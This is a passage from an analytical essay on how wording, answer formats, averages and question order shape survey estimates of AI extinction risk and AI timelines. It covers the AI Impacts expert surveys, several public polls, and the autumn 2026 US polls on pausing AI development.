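A good record on other questions doesn't show which estimate of extinction risk to believe. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament forecasts with the outcomes of 38 near-term questions. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability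 forecasts of existential risk*, also acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate rare events.

### A mean of 26% and a most common answer of 1%

The same set of percentages can also produce very different headlines, depending on which average is reported. In its June 2023 survey about the Center for AI Safety's statement, Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that the mean answer for all US adults would be 26%, the median 15% and the most common answer about 1%. About 13% of adults would say there was no chance.

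Ten invented answers show how all of these can be true at once:

0, 1, 1, 5, 13, 17, 30, 50, 60, 83

The ten answers add up to 260, so the mean is 26%. The median is 15%, halfway between the two middle answers, 13 and 17. The most common answer is 1%. The three answers of 50 or more make up almost three quarters of the total, so they largely determine the mean.

A newspaper could accurately report that Americans see a one in four chance of extinction from AI, or that their most common answer is one in a hundred. The first figure is the mean, and reporting it would probably leave readers thinking that most people answered near 26%. Rethink Priorities recommended showing the full spread of answers. Its summary of the result in a later report gave the most common answer and the median but left out the mean.

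It also cautioned that people who answer in percentages may not fully grasp what the numbers imply, and that their answers could be very sensitive to the wording and the options. A comparison with the institute's first survey suggests the same. Both surveys recruited through Prolific and asked for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage, but the median was 15% in Rethink Priorities' survey and 2% in the institute's. The institute surveyed only graduates, while Rethink Priorities adjusted its results to represent all US adults. The institute's tournament also took place before ChatGPT's release, while Rethink Priorities polled soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so a change in opinion could explain some of the gap. The gap between the surveys is still much smaller than the gap between the graduates' own two answers.

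### Drifting to the middle option

Pollsters can offer ranges so that people don't have to invent a number, but the ranges may suggest an answer. In their 2018 survey for GovAI, an AI governance research centre, Zhang and Dafoe asked each respondent about five of 15 global risks. They defined a global risk as something that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population. Respondents chose a range for the chance of each risk happening within ten years, and the middle option was 40–60%.

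Respondents gave the use of weapons of mass destruction an average likelihood of 49%. Taken literally, the averages for all 15 risks imply that about eight would happen within the decade, or 53% per risk, which falls within the middle answer option. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people might have centred their answers on the options offered, and warned against reading the percentages literally. They also considered whether respondents thought the world was in a worse state than it is, or had taken "significant negative impact" to mean something fairly mild. The last explanation fits the data poorly, since respondents on average rated the impact of the risks as between moderate and severe.

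If people did drift towards the middle, they probably did so for every risk, so the ranking of the risks is more trustworthy than the percentages. Respondents considered harm from AI less likely than most of the other risks. A pollster could test for this drift by giving half the sample a different set of ranges, with 1–5% in the middle, and checking whether that half gave lower estimates.

More ranges at the low end would also separate answers that wide ranges group together. If the lowest option is "under 5%", a person who means 2% and a person who means 1 in 30 million have to give the same answer. But a list that runs down to one in a million suggests to respondents that such answers are normal, much as the ten examples may have done for the graduates.

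## How wording moves the forecasts of AI researchers

The graduates who put the risk of extinction from AI at 2% and then at 1 in 30 million had no special knowledge of AI. People who build AI systems might have firmer views. In October 2023, AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI among researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of those contacted. AI Impacts randomly gave respondents different versions of several questions, so the results can show whether expertise reduces the effects of wording.

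The forecasts are out of date. AI Impacts ran another edition of the survey in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The dates below are therefore evidence of how wording affects forecasts, not of what researchers expect now.

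### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence" and others about "full automation of labor". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

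| Milestone | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task, but researchers put the occupation milestone 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't peculiar to one sample. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, something about the questions must have caused the gap. The questions differed in several ways, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know which difference was responsible.

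Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but this difference can't explain much of the gap. Someone asked about occupations could have given a later date because they expected a war to set research back. However, Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that the forecast for occupations reached 20% in 2051, by which time the forecast for tasks was above 50%. For disruption alone to account for that, it would have to prevent or delay at least three in five of the cases in which machines would otherwise have mastered every task by then. Few researchers can have expected disruption on that scale within 28 years.

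The questions leading up to the milestone also differed. People in the occupations group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Before forecasting full automation, they also named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable and gave a date for it. The largest categories of occupations named were computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), science (77) and health care (56). Someone who has just said that machines won't be able to replace judges until 2150 can't consistently give an earlier date for all occupations. People asked about every task did not have to name the hardest case.

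But the gap appeared before the final question. The occupations group expected machines to be able to replace surgeons and AI researchers only after 2050, later than the other group expected them to do every task, including surgery and AI research. The effect of the lead-in questions on the final one can't explain that difference. Researchers may think that a job involves more than its tasks, such as responsibility for the outcome. Or a named job may remind them of difficulties that "every task" does not bring to mind.

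When AI Impacts tested the questions in interviews, some people seemed to think of physical work when they considered occupations but not when they considered tasks. That could explain a late date for surgeons. It is a less convincing explanation for AI researchers, who do most of their work on computers and whose job was given the latest date of the four named.

Respondents may also have taken "full automation of labor" to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake when it describes the 2116 estimate as one that requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", which the definition explicitly ruled out. A researcher hurrying through the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes, could have misread the term in the same way.

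AI Impacts could measure the influence of the job list by asking half of the occupations group about full automation first. If that half still gave a date close to 2116, the definition would be the more likely cause.

Articles that give a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the paper. Seven gave a date for at least one milestone, and six of them reported only the forecast for tasks, while the other reported both. He recommended combining the two forecasts, and got 2073 when he weighted them equally and took the median across respondents. But respondents disagreed widely, and the middle half put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

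### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

A survey can ask for a forecast in two ways. In the fixed-years format, respondents give the chance that AI will reach a milestone within a stated number of years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they give the number of years until the chance reaches a stated level. AI Impacts randomly assigned half of its respondents to each format and kept them in it throughout. Each person gave three answers for each milestone, and Adamczewski reports the medians:

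| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The 50% chance of machines doing every task was 20 years away for the median respondent in one format and 40 years away in the other. (Asking about 40 years for tasks but 50 for everything else was a mistake in an earlier edition, which AI Impacts kept so that results would stay comparable.)

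To combine the formats, Grace and colleagues turned each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every future year. They used the gamma distribution, in which the chance of reaching the milestone within *t* years is

F(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/θ) *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*) d*x*

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches or compresses it in time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the probabilities approach 100%. A computer searches for the values of *k* and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers.

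A hypothetical respondent who gave the median answers for tasks in the fixed-probabilities format would put the chance at 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. A curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years fits these answers well, giving 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50. It misses the last answer slightly because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass exactly through three points.

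If this person's beliefs followed the same curve, they would have answered the other format with a 24% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 81% within 40. The median answers from people who were given that format were 10%, 30% and 50%. The two groups were alike on average, so the format must have caused most of this difference.

Grace and colleagues then averaged the curves year by year and found when the average reached 50%. For machines doing every task, this took 17 years (2040) among the 875 people given fixed probabilities and 34 years (2057) among the 837 given fixed years. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

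The fixed-years format produces later dates even for nearer, clearly defined milestones, such as the automation of retail salespeople's work. Half of the people asked about it in that format put the chance of automation by 2043 at 50% or more, while about 85% of those asked in the other format expected the chance to reach 50% by then. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found the same tendency. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate.

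No one has established why the two formats produce different forecasts. One possible explanation is that the fixed-probabilities format has respondents say when the chance will reach 90%, which implies that it eventually will. Respondents who doubted this could write "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years, but they had to think of that answer themselves. In the fixed-years format, doubtful respondents could simply give a low percentage.

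The forecast for occupations depends more on the curves. People given fixed years were not asked about any date after 2073, when their median estimate was still 10%, so the curves had to extend their answers far beyond that year. Adamczewski tried curves that passed through all three answers and found that the combined results barely changed. The gamma distribution is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but this doesn't make the extension into the next century any more reliable.

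Wording doesn't explain the change between surveys either. The combined forecast for when machines could do every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, though the question and both formats stayed the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. AI Impacts also recruited from four more conferences and journals in 2023, but the new respondents' answers were similar to the others'.

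*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler et al., 2025) reports a survey that used both formats and found no such gap. It asked AI researchers and the public when AI systems would have subjective experience. In the fixed-years format, researchers' median estimates were a 1% chance that such systems already existed in 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. In the fixed-probabilities format, their median date for a 10% chance was 2030. A straight line between the 2024 and 2034 estimates reaches 10% in about 2028, so the two formats nearly agree on that date. The small difference is in the opposite direction from the one in the AI Impacts survey.

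After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.88), or between researchers and the public (p = 0.38). The result is surprising because people in the fixed-probabilities format could not answer "never", which should have pushed their dates earlier. The surveys covered different subjects and used different curve-fitting methods, so it isn't clear why only one of them shows a gap. Pollsters can't assume that the fixed-years format will always double the predicted wait.

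### Four questions about extinction

Researchers' answers about catastrophe changed less with the wording. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", and another added "within the next 100 years". The third replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Earlier in the survey, all respondents had divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The sample sizes, medians and means below are from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and the paper. The last column is from the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

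| Outcome | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" effects of high-level machine intelligence | None | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

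The mean was 1.8 points lower with the 100-year limit, which could be chance because the margin of error is about 2.1. The share who gave at least 10% was also 6 points lower, with a margin of about 5. A small effect makes sense if most researchers who expect a catastrophe expect it this century. Changing the period from 50 years to 10 made a bigger difference in Rethink Priorities' poll of the public, but those periods were much shorter.

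The question about control produced a less logical result. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than that of extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the mean was 3.2 points higher. The standard deviations were 23 and 26 points, which gives a standard error of

√(23²/1321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

and a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 5.5. The 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction, though with only about 150 people per version it could have been chance. YouGov found something similar among the public, who were more concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race than about the human race ending. Naming a mechanism apparently makes a catastrophe seem more likely to experts too.

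The question that everyone answered had the lowest mean, even though it told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and "extremely bad" could cover outcomes other than extinction. Both features might have been expected to raise estimates. The requirement that five percentages add up to 100% probably lowered them, because anything a respondent gave to the worst outcome had to come from the other four. The median was still 5%, so the format mainly affected people with high estimates.

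Another change in the survey made almost no difference. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research and gave examples of such research. Half of the respondents saw an extra example about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.11. With 1,329 respondents, the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small effect, unlike YouGov's test of its pause question.

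### Dietterich's objection

All of these comparisons use questions that mention extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questionnaire and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

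Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in AI Impacts' survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be able to do or when. Other critics pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funders support effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Parts of the movement consider AI a threat to humanity's survival.

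The reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's leader Katja Grace, is strongest on whether worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. The 5% median is therefore unlikely to have come from worried researchers taking part in unusually large numbers.

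Dietterich's complaint about the questions would apply even if every invited researcher had answered. On that complaint, Grace cites the similar results across the four wordings. She also notes that half the respondents rated more familiar dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

The table offers some support for both of them. Only the last question in the table asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and it produced the lowest mean, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the estimates. But respondents answered that question before the direct ones about extinction, and may still have had the assumption in mind. AI Impacts also did not ask any group to name the worst plausible outcome without prompting. When YouGov gave British people a list of threats that included AI, about twice as many chose AI as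 had named it unprompted in another poll. AI researchers may need less prompting, but this survey can't show how much prompting affected their answers.

Grace also considers whether researchers write 5% when they mean something far smaller, as the graduates' second set of answers might suggest. She argues that someone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave a higher median, 9%, though that may be because worried people think about it more.

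Much of the dispute is about how the forecasts should be used. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and wants funding for people who will. Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough, and lists their inconsistency across wordings as one of the survey's main weaknesses. She argues for publishing them because people used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the survey shows otherwise. That conclusion can hold even if the median is off by several points. Such an error would matter much more in a cost–benefit calculation that used 5% as the probability of extinction, especially since the researchers' 5% also covers permanent disempowerment.

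### A share of votes reported as a probability

The wording used to report a survey's results can also mislead. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts repeatedly about AI progress. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel's members would then choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average forecast was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute reported that experts saw a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario, although the question had asked about the percentage of panel members who would choose it.

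A predicted share of votes is not necessarily a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate to fast and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so dramatic that the whole panel calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both would answer 23% if they reported the average share they expect, but only the second thinks there is a 23% chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

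The second expert might not even answer 23%. Someone who reports the most likely result instead of the average would answer 0%, and would switch to 100% if the chance of rapid progress rose from 49% to 51%. A critic made this argument in a November 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, and explained that asking about the panel's later verdict allowed them to reward accurate forecasts. Without such a verdict, it would be hard to decide which of three loosely described futures had come true.

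By 2 December the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would call the rapid scenario the closest match. It made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

The critic originally objected to the scenarios because even the slow one had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and no option described stagnation. An expert who expected very little progress had to predict votes for "slow", as did everyone who expected a good deal more. The author replied that "best matching" covered such cases, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. A split-sample experiment with a lower starting point could test whether the three descriptions also pulled forecasts upwards. The author said that the panel was running framing tests and would publish more about them.

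## Question order and what respondents read first

Asking AI researchers to name a job that machines would be slow to take over may have led them to forecast later dates for the automation of all jobs. Polls of the public often ask dozens of questions, so most answers about AI risk also follow earlier questions that could have influenced them.

### How an earlier question changes a later one

An earlier question can bring considerations to mind, as the inflation questions did for people asked about the Monetary Control Bill. It can also provide a standard of comparison, or put pressure on people to be consistent. A 1948 experiment by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley shows how strong that pressure can be. They asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters. About 36% said yes when this question came first, and 73% said yes when it followed a question about whether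 communist countries should admit American reporters. Most people wanted American reporters let in, and refusing the other side the same right a moment later would have looked unfair. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller increase, from 55% to 75%.

Respondents can also take a general question to exclude whatever the pollster has just asked about. In an experiment published in 1991, Norbert Schwarz, Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage or relationship and with their life as a whole. When the question about life came first, the correlation between the answers was 0.32. When the question about marriage came first, the correlation rose to 0.67, apparently because people still had their marriage in mind. But when an introduction presented the two questions as a pair, with marriage first, the correlation was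 only 0.18. These respondents seem to have thought the second question was about the rest of their life, because they had already reported on their marriage.

*Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* calls it an assimilation effect when question order brings neighbouring answers closer together, and a contrast effect when it moves them further apart. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* reports an assimilation effect in which people who had just rated a danger's probability and consequences gave an overall risk rating more in line with those answers. The researchers knew of no earlier work on question order in measuring risk perception.

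Asking about extinction first could affect later answers about AI in either direction. People might judge AI more harshly with extinction in mind, or find job losses minor by comparison. They might also leave extinction out when weighing AI's benefits and drawbacks, because they have already given their opinion on it.

### YouGov's opening question

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the August poll of 1,128 adult citizens, lists eleven questions in this order:

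| Place | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Likeliest causes of human extinction (up to three) | 16% chose robots or AI |
| 2 | Own understanding of AI and of the issues around it | 62% and 55% claimed at least a fair amount |
| 3 | Feelings about AI | 24% positive, 38% negative |
| 4 | Benefits and drawbacks for society | 25% more benefits, 36% more drawbacks |
| 5 | AI's impact on 17 areas | Positive answers ranged from 10% (democracy) to 43% (healthcare) |
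| 6–7 | Use of AI for leisure and for work or study | 34% never used it for leisure, and 34% never for work or study |
| 8–9 | Daily life and work without AI | About half expected no difference |
| 10 | Worry about own job and future career | 22% and 35% were worried |
| 11 | Jobs in the United States | 62% expected more losses than gains |

If YouGov asked the questions in this order, the extinction question was most likely to affect the third and fourth questions, because they came soon afterwards and were general enough for people to answer with almost anything about AI in mind. Within the fifth question, the items on American society and international peace were probably the most affected. People's reports of how often they used AI should have changed little.

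The direction of any effect is unclear. Everyone saw AI on a list with nuclear war and pandemics, which may have made it seem more dangerous. But most people didn't choose AI, and naming three likelier causes of extinction might have reassured them about it. Comparing people who chose AI with everyone else wouldn't reveal the direction, because those who chose it probably already thought worse of AI.

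Question order could also have affected the answers about jobs. Everyone rated AI's effect on job security before judging whether it would destroy more jobs than it created. The results were similar, with 58% calling the effect on job security negative and 62% expecting more losses than gains. Respondents may have wanted to be consistent, or they may already have had a settled view. YouGov asked its two general questions before asking about the 17 areas, so the areas could not influence the general answers.

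The published order may not be the order in which people answered the questions. YouGov left 66 other questions out of the document. It also labels the extinction question "tracking", which suggests that it repeats the question over time and may have asked it in a different part of the interview. Within the questions, YouGov lists the causes of extinction from most to least popular and the 17 areas by the share who answered "very positive". Because these lists are sorted by the results, they don't show the order respondents saw.

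Pollsters have good reason to put a tracking question first, because changes to the rest of the survey then can't affect the trend. To check whether the extinction question affected later answers, YouGov could have asked it at the end for a random half of the sample. With YouGov's sample size and weights, the margin of error on the share with negative feelings would have been about 7 points, so the test would have detected only a large effect.

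### What pollsters randomize

Pew Research Center's June 2025 survey asked about excitement and concern before it asked about AI's risks, so the risk questions can't explain why half of the respondents were more concerned than excited. According to the questionnaire, *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025), people first read the one-sentence definition of AI and said how much they had heard about it, then answered the question about excitement and concern.

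Later in the questionnaire, Pew randomized whether people rated AI's benefits or its risks first. It also randomized the order of items within lists and reversed many of the answer scales for some respondents. In another survey, Pew Research Center (2025) asked about AI's impact on different areas over 20 years. It varied the order of the areas but always put the answer "not sure" last.

Randomizing the question order averages an order effect across respondents but does not remove it. If 50% of people called the risks high when asked about them first and 60% did when asked second, Pew would report about 55%, a figure that neither order had produced. Randomizing does prevent either order from determining the whole result, and it lets researchers measure the difference.

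Pew has already collected the data for such a test. Its instructions call for recording which block each person saw first, and the 57% figure for people who rated AI's risks as high or very high combines both orders. With about 2,500 people in each group, a comparison of the two orders would have a margin of error of about 3 points.

The same data would also show whether explaining an answer affects later answers more than just giving it. On one of the survey's two forms, people who rated AI's benefits as high or low then wrote down their main reason. On the other form, Pew asked for reasons about the risks instead. Some people therefore rated AI's risks just after explaining their view of its benefits, while others had only rated the benefits.

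Elsey and Moss don't mention randomizing the question order in their April 2023 poll. They list its topics as a pause, regulation, worry, extinction, AI's intelligence, the most likely causes of extinction, and whether AI would do more good or harm. If people answered in that order, the question on good and harm came after several reminders of danger, yet 48% expected more good. An assimilation effect should have made these answers more pessimistic, so it can't explain why they were so much more optimistic than those in Monmouth's poll. A contrast effect could have contributed to the difference.

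In its June 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities varied the order of its two questions on the extinction statement, but its list of survey topics has both before the questions on worry and on the percentage chance of extinction. If that was the order, everyone had read a statement grouping extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war before estimating how likely it was. This could have raised the median estimate of 15%. Still, reading the statement doesn't seem to have made people much more worried. In June, 68% said they worried only a little or not at all, compared with 72% in April. But April's respondents had probably answered a question about a pause first, so this comparison doesn't show how people would have answered if no alarming question had come first.

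Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey also began with questions about global risks, according to GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*. Each respondent rated five of 15 risks. If those five were chosen at random, about a third of the 2,000 respondents rated harm from AI before saying whether they supported developing it. Comparing their answers with those of the other respondents would show how a question about AI's dangers affects later support, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points.

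### A direct test, on regulation

There is little direct evidence on how the order of questions about AI risk affects answers. The closest test is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which randomized the order of questions about regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The order had no detectable effect on answers about safety as a goal of regulation, and only small effects on answers about regulation by government.

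But before reaching any of the three subjects, every respondent rated AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", then said how predictable its consequences were and whether it required regulation. Answering those questions may have made the order of the later subjects matter less. The survey also can't show whether asking about risk raises support for regulation, because every respondent answered both questions.

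The classic experiments found much larger effects, of 20 to 37 points on the questions about communist reporters. Those questions encouraged people to apply one rule to both sides. Few questions about AI come in such pairs, so we can't assume effects of that size in AI polls. A closer equivalent would be asking whether China should pause AI development just before asking whether the United States should.

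### Headlines about extinction

Reading material can affect people's answers as an earlier question can. The articles on AI dangers, for example, shifted people's views. Some critics fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

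| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

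Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table compares people who read about existential risks with people who read nothing. The adjusted p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests.

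| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
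| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms. Only the rise in Study 1 was still statistically significant after the correction, so the other five could be due to chance.

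The only fall, of 0.42 points, was in the impact of immediate harms in Study 2. Study 3 did not reproduce it. The p-value in Study 3 was 0.45 before correction, which implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. Weighting the two studies equally gives an average fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so a small decline remains possible. Differences between the studies could also matter. In Study 2, half the participants were British, and each person rated one statement of each type instead of all of them.

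In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is odd if they took extinction literally. Perhaps many rated immediate harms near the top of the scale, which left little room to rate existential harms higher.

Separate ratings may also miss distraction, because a person can give high ratings to everything. Money and political attention are limited, so a trade-off might appear only when people have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically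 occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

A survey of about 5,600 US adults by Rethink Priorities in early 2025 fits this result. People who agreed that AI posed severe dangers also tended to agree with statements about present harms. About 1,400 people read a statement of concern about problems such as bias and privacy, and their average agreement was 1.4 on a scale from −3 to 3. A similar number read a version that put these problems ahead of more speculative ones, and their average agreement was 1.0. People were apparently more willing to endorse concern about present harms when the statement didn't also dismiss future ones.

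### Asking the same question twice

In the Clearer Thinking survey, Travis M. asked participants about their general concern, had them rate 16 problems, and then repeated the opening questions to see whether their answers had changed. The results could have shown how a long series of questions about danger affects general concern, but neither the technical report, *What concerns people about AI?*, nor the shorter *What's scaring people about AI?* gives the second set of answers. Under the heading "Did our study make people more concerned?", the technical report instead compares people who read short descriptions with people who read long ones, and both groups had rated the same 16 problems.

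If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 403 people would be enough to measure the missing average change to within about 0.08 points. The result would still be hard to interpret, because people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, or change it because they think the researcher expects them to. Asking a random half of respondents the general questions only at the end would remove the influence of a first answer for that group.

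Answering 16 similar questions in a row may also have made the answers more alike. The average correlation between the concerns was 0.48, which Travis M. took as evidence that people have an overall level of concern about AI. That is plausible, but some of the correlation could come from people getting used to answering in one part of the scale. Because he showed the problems in random order, he could check whether people rated superintelligence differently when it came early or late.

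*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports estimates that 89 attendees gave before and after an event at Harvard University. The mean estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose much more, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but because the ranges are so wide, a few people changing their answers can move the median by 20 points. The share who put the risk at 40% or higher went from 57% to 65%, a net change of about seven people.

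These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and their estimates were high before it began. The event came between the two questions, so the rise combines the effect of what they learned there with the effect of being asked twice. No comparison group answered twice without attending.

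## Stop, slow down or carry on: the US polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, whistleblowers from leading AI companies warned of catastrophe if the technology developed unchecked, as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported. Leaders of companies building the most advanced systems also called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). President Trump objected that slowing down would give China an advantage.

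The headline results of two US polls reported in September 2026 seemed to contradict each other. On 10 September, Common Dreams reported that 68% of voters backed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On the 30th, Quinnipiac University reported that only 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI.

### Speed, policy and superintelligence

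Some of these polls asked whether AI was moving too fast, others asked what companies or the government should do, and one asked about a single technology.

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. According to Fortune, 27% said "about right". A week earlier, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) had reported a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

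Quinnipiac University gave people four options for what AI companies in the United States should do and asked which came closest to their view. Thirty percent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% picked one of the other two options or gave no answer. On 18 September, CBS News had summed up its own poll by saying that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

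The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which had conducted the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, asked voters about superintelligent AI, defined in the survey as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, attributes the new survey to the firm itself and mentions no outside client. Of the voters surveyed, 58% opposed companies building such AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. News coverage appeared on 30 October, but the interviews took place at the end of September, at about the same time as AP-NORC's.

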